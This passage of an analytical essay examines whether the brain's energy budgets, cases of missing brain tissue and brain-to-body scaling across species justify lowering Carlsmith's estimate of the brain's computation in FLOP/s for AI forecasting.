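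*Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* suggests that the standard budgets may underestimate the energy synapses use to recycle the tiny packets that store their transmitters. The evidence is that recycling quickly falters when experimenters stop the cell from making ATP.

Howarth and colleagues' budget also underestimates how much energy rat brains use. They assumed that cellular upkeep takes 25 percent of the total and predicted that rat cortex uses 27.2 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute, but measurements of rat grey matter range from 33 to 50. They think uncertainty about upkeep is the most likely reason for the gap. If upkeep explained all of it, its share would rise to between 38 and 59 percent.

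### How many spikes the human cortex can afford

Lennie applied the rodent calculation to people. A human cortical neuron has longer fibres and more synapses than a rat's, and he estimated the number of synapses at 17,500. He calculated that one spike, including its effects on all the cells it reaches, uses 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, or 3.3 times as much as in a rat.

He then asked how many such spikes the cortex could pay for. From measurements of glucose use, he estimated that the human cortex produces 3.4e21 molecules of ATP a minute. About half of this drives the pumps, because drugs that disable them cut the brain's energy use by about 50 percent. Maintaining resting potentials takes 1.3e21, which leaves 3.9e20 for the pumping that follows spikes. That pumping costs 2.2e9 molecules per spike, and Lennie put the number of cortical neurons at 1.9e10. The average firing rate is then

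3.9e20 ÷ (2.2e9 × 1.9e10 × 60) = about 0.16 spikes per second

At that rate, a typical neuron fires about once every six seconds. If active neurons fired 50 times a second and the rest were silent, only 1 in 312 could be active at a time. Lennie used the squid-based estimate of the energy each spike uses, but applying the 2012 correction to his figures raises the average firing rate only to about 0.2 spikes per second.

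Lennie also recalculated the rate with several assumptions chosen to lower the energy used per spike or raise the energy available, and got 0.94 spikes a second. Quanta gives an average of 4 spikes a second for "our neurons", but that is the rate used in the rodent budgets. At 1.8 spikes a second, the human cortex alone would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, according to Lennie's main estimate. With his lowest estimate of energy use, the cortex would reach that point at 3.1 spikes a second.

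Multiplying Lennie's firing rate by his synapse count gives about 5e13 spikes through synapses per second in the cortex. This is within Carlsmith's range for the whole brain, but the two estimates aren't independent, because Carlsmith also relied largely on energy calculations for his firing rates.

### Where the budgets disagree

The table below gives each budget as shares of all the energy the tissue uses. The Attwell and Laughlin figures include their estimate that cellular upkeep takes 25 percent in rodent grey matter. The "synapses" column includes the energy used for currents in receiving cells and for releasing and recycling transmitters.

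| Budget | Tissue | Synapses | Spikes | Resting potentials | Cellular upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attwell and Laughlin | Rodent grey matter | 30% | 35% | 10% | 25% |
| Howarth and colleagues | Rat cerebral cortex | 44% | 16% | 15% | 25% |
| Howarth and colleagues | Rat cerebellar cortex | 18% | 10% | 34% | 38% |
| Lennie | Human cerebral cortex | 13% with spikes | In previous column | 38% | About 48% |
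| Jamadar and colleagues | Human grey matter | 61% | 9% | 20% | 11% |

Estimates of the share of energy used for upkeep range from about a tenth to about a half, partly because none of the studies in this table measured it directly. Lennie subtracted all the energy used by the pumps and counted the remainder as upkeep. Howarth and colleagues assumed 25 percent for the cerebral cortex. For the cerebellum, they attributed to upkeep the whole difference between measured energy use and the signalling energy they predicted.

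Researchers also disagree about whether maintaining the resting potential counts as signalling. The resting potential carries no signal itself, but a neuron couldn't respond to signals without it. Howarth and colleagues count it as signalling, while Jamadar and colleagues don't. Counting it as non-signalling raises the non-signalling share of the cerebral cortex's energy use from 25 to 40 percent in Howarth and colleagues' budget and from about 48 to 86 percent in Lennie's.

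The cerebellum uses so much energy on resting potentials because its granule cells each have to maintain the voltage along a very thin axon about 4.5 millimetres long. White matter, the bundles of fibres that connect distant regions, uses an even larger share of its energy on resting potentials. Jamadar and colleagues put that share at 58 percent, with only 18 percent for signalling and 24 percent for upkeep. An average for the whole brain therefore depends on how much of each tissue it includes.

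Raichle cites estimates that signalling uses 60 to 80 percent of the whole brain's energy, though he advises caution about how researchers derived them. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* reports a study by Hyder and colleagues in which non-signalling energy was about 20 percent of the total.

#### What cells do besides signalling

Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016) measured several kinds of upkeep directly in *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*. They kept slices of young rats' brains alive, used drugs to block one process at a time, and recorded the change in oxygen level with a microelectrode. From that change they calculated how much the slice's oxygen consumption had fallen.

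Rebuilding the cell's internal skeleton used the most energy. Neurons constantly take apart and reassemble two kinds of protein fibre, actin and microtubules, which accounted for 25 and 22 percent of the rat brain slices' oxygen use. Making lipids, the fatty molecules in membranes, took another 18 percent. Making new proteins took surprisingly little. These percentages don't transfer directly to a living adult brain, because the rats were still developing and neurons in a slice signal less, having lost most of their normal inputs.

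As with the making of receptors, some of this upkeep may also support learning. Actin gives dendritic spines their shape, and a spine can grow when its synapse becomes stronger. The oxygen measurements can't separate the energy used for that growth from the energy used for routine repairs.

### Computation and communication

In *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, Levy and Calvert (2021) classified the cortex's energy use by purpose instead of by cell process. In their scheme, a neuron computes when it combines the signals arriving at its synapses to determine when it fires. Communication is sending the result, which includes carrying the spike along the axon and releasing transmitter at the far end.

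*Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, an earlier version of the paper, estimates that the human cortex uses 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication. The brain takes in about 20 watts of glucose, but cells lose much of that as heat while making ATP. Other parts of the brain and cellular upkeep also use some of the energy.

Levy and Calvert use this definition to work out how many synaptic signals a neuron should collect before firing if evolution favours the most information per joule. Counting only the energy used for computation gives an unrealistic answer, because each spike also uses a large fixed amount of energy for communication. With both included, their formula gives an optimum of about 2,000 signals, near the 2,500 they calculated using another method.

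The factor of 35 is less certain than the title implies. An earlier version of the paper, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020), gave computation twice as much power as the later version did and put communication at just over 20 times computation. Levy and Calvert's figures are also hard to reconcile with those of Howarth and colleagues, who assigned half of all signalling energy to receptors on the receiving side of the synapse, where a neuron combines its inputs. The ratio depends on the assumed firing rate, the energy used by each synaptic signal and how much of the total energy use is assigned to the axon.

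Whatever the exact ratio, communication in this sense isn't maintenance. A neuron in the visual cortex that detects an edge has to signal other neurons, and so does one that detects falling blood pressure. Levy and Calvert distinguish communication from computation, but thinking and running the body each require both.

### Why an energy share is not a share of computation

Suppose an office server uses 200 watts overnight while it indexes documents, checks payments for fraud and trains a small neural network. In the morning someone opens a spreadsheet, and the power rises 5 percent, to 210 watts. That small increase doesn't mean the other 200 watts only kept the server running. Another server might use 200 watts with no programs open, so an investigator would have to look at what each machine is doing to tell the two cases apart.

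Some of the brain's background activity may do useful work. *Neuroscience of Behavior* argues that activity unrelated to any current movement maintains plans, predictions and goals, which lets an animal compare alternatives before it acts. Jamadar and colleagues describe a theoretical argument that a quieter brain would be slow to respond, because neurons already near their firing threshold need only a little more input to fire. An AI would need its own way to remember and plan, but it might not need to keep neurons near a threshold. Nobody has worked out how much of the brain's background energy goes to each of these uses.

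General anaesthesia can cut the brain's glucose use to roughly half its resting level, a change ten times as large as the one between rest and a task. A large part of the brain's resting energy use therefore depends on being awake. The whole drop can't be attributed to thinking, though, because anaesthetics suppress many kinds of activity at once, including some that regulates the body.

A computer chip can do a lot of arithmetic with a tiny share of its energy. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites estimates that adding two 32-bit numbers can take about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory can take about 1.3 nanojoules, some 64,000 times as much. A chip that performed 1e12 such additions a second and fetched fresh numbers for each one would spend 0.02 watts on arithmetic and 1,300 watts on fetching. It would make no sense to scale down the count of 1e12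 additions per second because they use less than 0.002 percent of the energy. For the same reason, it would make no sense to reduce the brain's figure of 1e15 FLOP/s because cortical computation uses only 0.1 watts of the brain's 20.

Energy use doesn't rise in proportion to spikes. In Howarth and colleagues' model of the cerebellum, doubling the granule cells' firing rate from 3 to 6 spikes a second increased signalling energy by only 17 percent. Most of the energy went to processes that don't depend on firing rate, such as maintaining resting potentials. In an estimate of computation that counts spikes through synapses, the same change would double the count at every synapse those cells feed.

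Cellular upkeep is the simplest case of energy use that doesn't affect the compute estimate. A hypothetical brain runs on 20 watts, spends 40 percent of that on upkeep and passes 1e14 spikes through synapses every second. At Carlsmith's 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, reproducing those signals takes 1e14 to 1e16 FLOP/s. If the cells needed no upkeep, the brain would use only 12 watts, but the same number of spikes would cross its synapses, so the estimate would not change.

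Upkeep can affect the estimate indirectly, through the firing rate. Lennie assumed that the pumps use half of the cortex's energy and that most of the rest goes to upkeep and other work unrelated to signalling. If the pumps used 40 percent, less energy would remain for spikes and the average rate would fall from 0.16 to 0.02 spikes per second. If they used 60 percent, it would rise to 0.30. The cortex's synapses, which number about 3.3e14, could then transmit a total of 7e12 to 1e14 spikes per second. This fifteenfold range is a serious uncertainty in any estimate that derives its firing rate from energy use. But Lennie set aside the energy for upkeep before calculating how many spikes the remaining energy could support, so taking 40 percent off the resulting FLOP/s for upkeep would subtract it twice.

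## What people and animals with missing brain tissue can still do

Cases of missing brain tissue can help distinguish the neurons used for thinking from those that run the body, which measurements of energy use don't do. If someone loses a brain region and can still breathe normally or reason, that ability doesn't depend on the lost region. But these cases can't show how much computation the lost tissue performed, because other regions may have taken over its work, or it may have done something nobody tested.

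### Bodies that run without most of the cortex

*Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (Merker, 2007) reviews experiments in which surgeons removed the cortex from rats and cats. After recovering, the rats could stand, climb, groom, swim and eat, and a casual observer watching them in a cage would have noticed nothing wrong. They could mate, and females that had lost the cortex soon after they were born raised pups to maturity. The rats without a cortex did as well as intact rats on several learning tests but lost some skilled movements. Cats that had lost the cortex in infancy could use sight to choose the correct arm of a maze.

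How much tissue the rats were missing is less clear. According to *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, Merker later reported that some were "mesencephalic", meaning they had lost most of the brain above the midbrain as well as the cortex. Rats also depend less on the cortex than people do.

The nearest human equivalent is hydranencephaly, in which most of the cerebral hemispheres are missing at birth, often because of a stroke in the womb. Fluid fills the space, but the brainstem and cerebellum can remain intact. Some cortex usually survives, though it may be disconnected or too damaged to work. A newborn with the condition can seem healthy, and doctors sometimes miss it for months. Breathing and heartbeat therefore don't need most of the cortex.

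During the first year these children always develop movement problems, and many have seizures or difficulty controlling their temperature. The temperature problems could mean that the cortex helps regulate temperature, or that the original damage also reached the hypothalamus. Many of the children die young, though some live for decades with good care.

The evidence about their mental abilities is thin. The neurologist Alan Shewmon and his colleagues examined four of these children in 1999 and judged all four conscious. Merker read more than 26,000 emails from a parents' support group and spent a week with five families, according to a passage reproduced in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*. Science News' *Consciousness in the Raw* reports that some children learned to turn on a toy with a switch. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* describes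 a claim that the children respond differently to caregivers and strangers, but it also says the condition leaves patients unable to move, which is hard to reconcile with operating a switch.

Coenen (2007), in *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?*, objected that Merker's evidence concerns wakefulness, which is different from conscious experience. Both wakefulness and conscious experience would fall far short of the tasks Carlsmith wants a computer to match, such as writing software.

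The brains of adults in a vegetative state also still regulate much of the body. These patients breathe without a machine and sleep and wake in cycles, but show no sign of awareness. Terri Schiavo, an American woman, lived this way for 15 years with a feeding tube. At her autopsy in 2005, her brain weighed 615 grams, about half the expected weight.

A patient who doesn't respond may still be thinking. In 2006 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and his colleagues asked a woman diagnosed as being in a vegetative state to imagine playing tennis. An fMRI scan showed activity in a brain region involved in planning movement, as it did in healthy volunteers. The diagnosis alone therefore doesn't prove that a patient's body is running without thought.

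### Bodies without a working brain

Shewmon also studied people whose bodies survived a diagnosis of brain death, the permanent loss of all brain function, which most countries treat as legal death. In 1998 he reported about 175 cases in which the heart kept beating for at least a week after the diagnosis, and he had enough detail to analyse 56 of them. One was a boy who developed meningitis at age four. His body lived for about 20 years on a ventilator, growing and healing wounds, and an autopsy found no recognisable brain tissue. Some pregnant women's bodies have sustained a fetus for weeks after the diagnosis.

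Shewmon's cases suggest that the heart, gut, kidneys and immune system do much of their own regulation. If so, the brain mostly adjusts organs that can run without it, although it has to drive breathing. But these bodies relied on carers for ventilation and tube feeding, and such patients often need warming or replacement hormones too.

Critics also question whether every patient had lost all brain function. The usual bedside tests check brainstem reflexes and the drive to breathe, but not the hypothalamus. In some patients the hypothalamus continues to release vasopressin, so part of the brain is still regulating the body. The boy's autopsy is stronger evidence against this objection than most of the cases provide, but it doesn't show when the last of his brain tissue stopped working.

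### Thought when the brain loses control of the body

In locked-in syndrome, damage to the front of the brainstem cuts the pathways that carry commands to the muscles. Patients are awake and can think, but most can move only their eyes and eyelids. Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French magazine editor, developed the syndrome after a stroke in 1995. He wrote a memoir by blinking his left eye to choose each letter as an assistant recited the alphabet.

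Bauby's case shows that a person can compose a book with almost no control of movement. It is much weaker evidence about bodily regulation, because the circuits that control heartbeat and blood pressure can survive the injury. Damage slightly higher in the brainstem can cause a coma by destroying the circuits that keep the cortex awake. Human thought depends on those circuits, though an AI wouldn't need an equivalent.

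An injury high in the spinal cord disrupts regulation more directly, by cutting the brain off from the sympathetic nerves. Blood pressure may fall sharply when the patient sits up, and the body can't sweat or shiver normally below the injury. If the injury is high enough, the patient also needs a ventilator. Many patients can still reason and work, though some have cognitive problems, which may come from a head injury in the same accident or from low blood pressure.

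These patients have lost the connections between the brain and much of the body, but they still have the brain neurons that regulate the body. Their cases show that thought can continue when the brain's signals don't reach the organs, but not that it could continue without the neurons that send those signals.

A few patients have lost parts of the cortex that Kleckner and colleagues assign to regulating the body. Scientific American describes one, known as Roger, with damage to the insula, the anterior cingulate and the medial prefrontal cortex. In an experiment, he could tell whether he or a computer program was controlling a blue box, despite his severe memory loss. *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits* reports an interview with another patient, who had lost the insula on both sides to an infection. He said he had a sense of self, and when the interviewer suggested that his mind belonged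 to someone else, he asked when the brain transplant had taken place.

Both patients survived, so these regions aren't essential for keeping the body alive. But the tests covered self-awareness and conversation, not blood pressure or digestion, so they can't show whether regulation got worse. The cortex may matter mainly when reflexes are not enough. Merker gives the example of breathing, which needs no attention until blood gases reach dangerous levels. The person then panics at the feeling of suffocation and has to decide how to respond, for example by clearing the airway or leaving the room.

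### Living with one hemisphere

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one cerebral hemisphere to stop severe epilepsy, an operation called a hemispherectomy. A surgeon quoted in Live Science's *How much of your brain do you need to survive?* says they leave the brainstem, thalamus and basal ganglia alone. The patient therefore keeps the main circuits that run the body but loses the use of up to half of the cortex.

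*The Cognitive Outcome of Hemispherectomy in 71 Children* (Pulsifer, Brandt and colleagues, 2004) followed up patients from Johns Hopkins Hospital an average of 5.4 years after surgery. The researchers tested intelligence, language and the ability to copy shapes, and asked parents about behaviour and everyday skills. Among the 53 patients who also had IQ scores from before the operation, IQ changed by less than 15 points in 34, fell by 15 or more in 11 and rose by 15 or more in 8.

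| Cause of the epilepsy | Patients tested before and after | Average IQ before | Average IQ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen syndrome, a progressive inflammation of one hemisphere | 31 | 80.5 | 75.7 |
| Cortical dysplasia, abnormal development before birth | 15 | 40.6 | 40.1 |
| Strokes and malformed blood vessels | 7 | 72.7 | 78.7 |

The small changes don't mean that the lost hemisphere had been doing nothing useful. These children already scored well below the population average of 100 before surgery, and the removed hemisphere was diseased. By then it may have contributed little, or even disrupted the other hemisphere with seizures. *Cognitive performance in distinct groups of children undergoing epilepsy surgery* reports that children whose epilepsy involved a whole hemisphere had the lowest scores of the groups studied but the greatest potential to improve after surgery, which fits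 this explanation. Removing a healthy hemisphere from an adult could have a very different effect.

Patients also have clear impairments after the operation. Many in the Johns Hopkins group had trouble riding a bicycle or using scissors because one side of the body was weak. Among those with Rasmussen syndrome, patients who had lost the left hemisphere averaged 66 on a test of understanding words, compared with 89 for those who had lost the right. Some of this gap existed before surgery, so the disease probably caused much of it.

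Later results are similarly mixed. According to *The role of early immunotherapy in rasmussen’s encephalitis*, a study of 44 patients with Rasmussen syndrome reported stable cognition in 64 percent after surgery. *Seizure and cognitive behavioral outcomes following hemispherectomy for epilepsy* reported improvement in 66 percent of 53 children in Boston and decline in 9 percent. The outlook is worse for hemimegalencephaly, in which one hemisphere grows abnormally large. *Hemispherotomy in Infants with Hemimegalencephaly* cites earlier studies in which 70 to 92 percent of patients had moderate or severe intellectual disability long after surgery.

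#### How the remaining hemisphere compensates

A young brain can reorganise after damage. Live Science describes a woman known as EG who has no left temporal lobe, probably because of a cyst early in childhood. That region normally handles much of language, yet EG has an above-average vocabulary and speaks Russian as a second language. Brain scans showed that her language processing had moved to the right side.

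Kliemann and colleagues (2019) scanned six adults who had had a hemisphere removed in childhood. The remaining hemisphere contained the same main networks found in people with both hemispheres, but the connections between different networks were stronger. The sample was small and included only people who had recovered well and could lie still in a scanner, so it can't represent everyone who has the operation.

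Marlene Behrmann and Michael Granovetter tested how well people recognised words and faces after losing a hemisphere in childhood, at an average age of five and a half. Behrmann told Pitt Med's *Overheard* that patients scored about 80 percent on both, whichever hemisphere they had kept. These scores don't show that half a brain retains 80 percent of a whole brain's ability. On a test with two possible answers, for example, someone guessing would score 50 percent, and recognising a face is a much narrower skill than managing a project.

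Reorganisation makes it harder to infer the brain's computational budget from these cases. If the right hemisphere takes over language, it may have less capacity for its usual work, and a test of language alone would not detect that loss. But if one hemisphere can do both jobs well, the normal brain may have had spare capacity. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to give a broad set of demanding tests to patients who were healthy before they lost the tissue, but surgeons don't remove healthy hemispheres.

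#### Which patients become famous

Books and news stories tend to feature the best recoveries. In *Half a Brain is Enough*, Battro followed a boy called Nico, whose surgeons disconnected his right hemisphere when he was three years and seven months old. Nico was at the top of his class in spoken and written language. But he limped, had limited use of his left arm and had lost half of his field of vision. Battro warned against generalising from such a fortunate case.

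Research can also leave out the patients who do worst. *Structural White Matter Correlates of the Crowding Effect* began with 34 people who had had a hemisphere surgically disconnected, but excluded nine because they couldn't complete the brain scans. *Modified Vertical Parasagittal Sub-Insular Hemispherotomy* reports a wider range of outcomes, from two patients who finished university to six (26 percent) with cognitive impairments too serious for them to live as part of ordinary society. The study had no test scores from before and after surgery, so it can't show how much of the impairment the operation caused.

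### The man with "90 percent of his brain missing"

The popular story of a man who lived normally with only a tenth of a brain comes from a 2007 report in *The Lancet* by Lionel Feuillet and colleagues. The man was a 44-year-old French civil servant, married with two children, who went to hospital because of mild weakness in his left leg. Scans showed that fluid filled most of his skull, leaving a thin layer of brain around the edge. His IQ was 75, which is low but didn't stop him from holding a job.

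Feuillet judged by eye that the man's brain was at least 50 to 75 percent smaller than normal, but his team hadn't measured its volume, and the report never showed that he had lost 90 percent of it. The man had hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain's internal chambers, and doctors had drained the fluid when he was an infant. Merker distinguishes hydrocephalus from hydranencephaly because in hydrocephalus the expanding chambers squeeze and distort the cortex without necessarily destroying it.

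A thin layer of tissue could still contain a lot of cortex. If the inside of the skull were a sphere of 1,400 cubic centimetres, a layer one centimetre thick lining it would have a volume of about 520 cubic centimetres. That is roughly the volume of grey matter in an ordinary cortex, even though a scan would show fluid in more than 60 percent of the skull. Much of the missing volume could be white matter and water.

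The man may have lost many neurons or synapses, but nobody counted them, and a scan of the brain's volume doesn't measure either number. His case therefore gives no reason to cut Carlsmith's estimate from 1e15 FLOP/s to 1e14.

### Whether desk work needs a cerebellum

Carlsmith says that some tasks don't require the whole brain. His main example is the cerebellum, which has about 80 percent of the brain's neurons. A very small number of people are born without one, a condition called cerebellar agenesis. Some reportedly have nearly normal intelligence, but others have severe cognitive impairments, and some researchers dispute claims that patients have no symptoms. Live Science mentions one woman who had problems with speech and movement but only learned in her twenties that she had no cerebellum.

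Carlsmith still doesn't cut his estimate by 80 percent, partly because the cerebellum has a much smaller share of the brain's mass and energy use, and perhaps of its synapses. Textbook figures support his guess about synapses. Roughly 50 billion granule cells receive about four inputs each, and 15 million larger Purkinje cells receive up to 200,000 each, for a total of about 3e12 synapses, or 0.3 to 3 percent of the brain's total. Leaving out the cerebellum would therefore do little to lower an estimate that counts spikes through synapses, unless cerebellar synapses were unusually active.

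His more important reason is that his budget has to cover tasks such as neurosurgery, which probably need the cerebellum. He also thinks it would be surprising if evolution had kept a large, resource-intensive part of the brain that wasn't needed.

Both reasons are weaker for an AI that only does desk work. Software that reviews contracts doesn't need to control a scalpel. Evolution could also have kept the cerebellum because animals have to move well, whether or not it helps people read contracts. Carlsmith accepts that language and scientific reasoning might not need the whole brain.

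The cerebellum may still contribute to desk work in other ways. Adults with damage to it can have trouble with planning and language as well as movement. Evelina Fedorenko, the neuroscientist who studied EG, told Live Science that cerebellar damage, unlike most brain damage, tends to cause more severe problems in children than in adults, because the cerebellum plays a key role in development. If the cerebellum contributes to thought mainly by helping other regions learn, an AI might need the equivalent computation only during training.

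The table shows how much of 1e15 FLOP/s would remain for desk work under increasingly generous assumptions. It uses the neuron counts and masses from Azevedo and colleagues.

| Tissue left out | Left by neuron count | Left by mass |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebellum | 2e14 | 9e14 |
| Cerebellum and everything else outside the cerebral hemispheres | 1.9e14 | 8.2e14 |
| All of the above and one hemisphere | 9.5e13 | 4.1e14 |

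Clinical cases give some support for leaving out the cerebellum, but the other two rows leave out too much. The second leaves out the thalamus, the cortex's main source of sensory signals, which surgeons take care to preserve. The third also assumes that one hemisphere is enough for demanding work. Many people with one hemisphere score well below average on intelligence tests, and Carlsmith's examples of cognitive tasks include Putnam mathematics problems, which most people with two healthy hemispheres can't solve.

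## How brain size scales with body size across species

Few patients are missing brain tissue, and most of them had a disease that also affected the rest of the brain. Comparing healthy animals of different sizes avoids that problem. A cow's brain weighs roughly a thousand times as much as a mouse's, but a cow doesn't seem a thousand times as intelligent. One long-standing explanation is that much of the extra tissue runs the cow's larger body, and only the rest can add to its intelligence.

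### Jerison's formula

The psychologist Harry Jerison turned this idea into a formula in his 1973 book *Evolution of the Brain and Intelligence*. He plotted brain mass against body mass for many mammals and fitted a line through the points. With both masses in grams, the line is

expected brain mass = 0.12 × (body mass)^(2/3)

The exponent of 2/3 means that an animal eight times as heavy as another is expected to have a brain only four times as heavy. Body surface area grows at the same rate, and Jerison thought larger animals needed more brain tissue to handle signals from their larger surface. He therefore took the expected mass as the part of the brain that serves the body, and any excess as the part available for intelligence. Dividing an animal's actual brain mass by its expected brain mass gives its encephalization quotient, or EQ.

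A 65 kg person has an expected brain mass of about 194 grams and an actual brain mass of about 1,350 grams, which gives an encephalization quotient (EQ) of about 7. On Jerison's interpretation, the expected mass is the part that serves the body, or 14 percent of the brain. If computation were spread evenly by mass, subtracting that share would reduce Carlsmith's estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s to 8.6e14.

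The table also applies the formula to a very large and a very small mammal. The elephant's brain mass comes from a dissected African elephant, and its body mass is a round figure for the species.

| Animal | Body | Actual brain | Expected brain | Share that serves the body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pygmy shrew | 5 g | 0.1 g | 0.35 g | 350% |
| Human | 65 kg | 1,350 g | 194 g | 14% |
| African elephant | 5,000 kg | 4,619 g | 3,509 g | 76% |

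The elephant's excess is about 1,110 grams, close to a person's 1,156, although its EQ is only 1.3. Estimates of that EQ vary, and *Aging*, a review of what researchers can learn from elephants about growing old, gives about 2.0, which would lower the bodily share to 50 percent.

The shrew's result is impossible, since no animal can use more than its whole brain to run its body. Pigs show the same problem. Minervini, Accogli and colleagues (2016), in *Brain Mass and Encephalization Quotients in the Domestic Industrial Pig (Sus scrofa)*, calculated an EQ of 0.38 for adult pigs, which means the formula predicts a brain 2.6 times as heavy as their actual brain. Pigs still breathe, digest and keep warm, so the predicted mass can't be the amount of brain tissue a body needs.

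Results like these are unavoidable because Jerison's line runs through the middle of the data, so many species must fall below it. A typical mammal, such as a cat, can learn and remember, but it lies close to the line, so this reasoning would leave it almost no brain tissue for intelligence. The tissue it uses for learning and memory is part of the average too. The 194 grams is therefore the brain that a typical mammal of human size would have for all purposes, including thinking.

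The share also depends on which animals set the average. According to *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition*, the human EQ is seven compared with other mammals but three compared with other primates. An EQ of three would mean that 33 percent of the human brain serves the body. The exponent matters too, and some researchers have preferred 0.75, which they link to the rate at which animals use energy. If a line with that exponent matches Jerison's for a 1 kg animal, it gives an expected human brain of 275 grams, which would put the share at 20 percent.

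### Whether bigger bodies need more neurons

An elephant weighs about 77 times as much as a person. If the number of neurons needed to run a body increased in proportion to its surface area, an elephant would need about 18 times as many as a person.

In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted the cells in half of one adult male elephant's brain and doubled the results. They counted nuclei, the same method that produced the figure of 86 billion neurons for humans. The elephant had 257 billion neurons, 97.5 percent of them in the cerebellum. Its cerebral cortex weighed more than twice as much as a human's but had only a third as many neurons, 5.6 billion.

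The rest of the elephant's brain, which includes the main regulating circuits, had 0.74 billion neurons, compared with 0.69 billion in people. The human count excluded the medulla, and without the medulla the elephant's count was 0.66 billion. A much larger body doesn't seem to need more neurons in these regions. But the elephant's tissue was about four times as heavy, so its neurons may be larger, with longer fibres and possibly more synapses. Computation estimated from spikes through synapses could therefore still be higher in the elephant.

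The elephant count is also more detailed than the human one. The medulla had 81 million neurons, and the diencephalon, which contains the hypothalamus and thalamus, had 97 million. Even with the thalamus included, the two regions make up only 0.07 percent of the elephant's neurons and 3.6 percent of its brain mass.

The elephant's cerebellum has 251 billion neurons, or 44.8 for each neuron in the cortex. Mammals average about 4.2, and at that ratio the elephant's cerebellum would have about 23 billion. Its large body doesn't seem to explain the difference, since other large mammals don't have a cerebellum like it. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues speculate that the extra neurons process touch and movement in the trunk, which has no bones or joints to limit how it bends. If they are right, most of the neurons in an elephant's brain are there for sensorimotor control of the trunk rather than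 because its body is large.

Herculano-Houzel argues that researchers should compare neuron counts without adjusting for body size. She had earlier proposed that cognitive ability depends on the total number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum. Elephants should be far ahead of people by that measure, but the 2014 paper emphasises the cortex alone. This change makes the theory look somewhat fitted to the result, although she had correctly predicted that an elephant's cortex would have fewer neurons than a person's.

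Her counts also show why a share of brain mass is hard to convert into a share of neurons. A gram of human cortex, including the white matter beneath it, has about seven times as many neurons as a gram of elephant cortex. In rodents, brain mass increases faster than the number of neurons, while in primates the two increase at nearly the same rate. The 194 grams in Jerison's formula comes from an average over many kinds of mammal, so it may represent far fewer neurons than 194 grams of human brain.

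### Which measure predicts intelligence

Capuchin monkeys have higher EQs than great apes, but apes behave more flexibly. This is one reason to doubt that an animal's intelligence depends on how far its brain exceeds the expected size. If it did, EQ should predict how well different species do on cognitive tests.

Deaner and colleagues (2007) compared several measures of brain size with a score for general cognitive ability, based on many earlier experiments on primates. Absolute brain size predicted the scores best, and EQ did poorly. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* describes the result as counterintuitive. If larger bodies take up more of the brain's capacity, the smaller-bodied of two species with equally large brains should be cleverer.

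Van Schaik, Jacobs and colleagues (2024) found a similar result in a later experiment, *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates*, using data from 421 animals in 41 species. An experimenter hid food under one of three cups, and the animal had to choose a cup immediately or after 15 or 30 seconds. Species with larger brains did better, while EQ made no detectable difference. The link with brain size was weak in the full sample but strong in the 11 species with at least ten animals tested. Among those 11, species with larger brains scored better even with no delay, so the test probably measured attention as well as memory.

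These findings are good evidence against EQ as a measure of intelligence, but they don't show that the body needs little of the brain. EQ is the ratio of actual to expected brain mass, and an animal with a low ratio can still have a large excess over the expected mass. At realistic sizes, a 3 kg capuchin with a 70 gram brain has an EQ of 2.8, and a 120 kg gorilla with a 500 gram brain has an EQ of 1.7. But subtracting the expected mass leaves 45 grams for the capuchin and 208 grams for the gorilla. Jerison's estimate of the body's share could therefore be about right even though EQ ranks the two species wrongly.

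### Comparing males and females of one species

Carel van Schaik and his colleagues tried to measure how much brain tissue the body requires by comparing males and females of the same species. *A farewell to the encephalization quotient* (van Schaik, Triki and colleagues, 2021) covers 18 primate species in which males are at least 20 percent heavier than females. The sexes have the same body plan and senses, so if they are also equally intelligent, any extra brain tissue in the males should be there to run their larger bodies.

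One study compared the average wild male with the average wild female of each species and found that brain mass scales with body mass with an exponent of 0.27. Measurements of individual animals gave 0.21, which is too low because body mass rises and falls with food and pregnancy while brain mass hardly changes. An older study of dog breeds, whose body sizes vary thirtyfold, had also found 0.27. With that exponent, doubling an animal's body mass raises its brain mass by 21 percent, compared with 59 percent under Jerison's formula.

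The exponent alone doesn't determine how large the bodily part is. To fix the size, van Schaik, Triki and colleagues drew their line through the pygmy shrew, as if the shrew's whole brain served its body. This gives

bodily part = 0.065 × (body mass)^0.27

which they describe as a minimum. Their sample didn't include people, but they applied the formula to extinct human relatives. For a 65 kg person it gives 1.3 grams, or about 0.1 percent of the brain. For a 5,000 kg elephant it gives 4.2 grams.

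Those figures are too low for real brains. The human hypothalamus alone weighs about 4 grams, and the medulla of the elephant that Herculano-Houzel and colleagues dissected weighed 75 grams.

The formula also conflicts with the assumption behind it. The 2021 paper gives average brain volumes of 1,498 millilitres for men and 1,326 for women, and argues that the sexes differ little or not at all in intelligence. By its method, most or all of the 172 millilitre difference should therefore belong to the bodily part. But the formula puts the bodily part of either brain at less than 2 grams, so subtracting it leaves the difference almost unchanged. This happens because the exponent describes how the whole brain grows with the body, but the formula applies it to a tiny portion of the brain.

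Within a species, an animal with a 10 percent heavier body has a brain about 2.6 percent heavier. If none of the additional tissue is for cognition, the part of the brain that runs the body accounts for the whole increase. That part would have to make up about 26 percent of the smaller animal's brain if it grew in proportion to body mass, or about 40 percent if it grew in proportion to surface area. Forecasters can therefore derive shares anywhere from 0.1 to 40 percent from the same exponent, depending on how they convert it.

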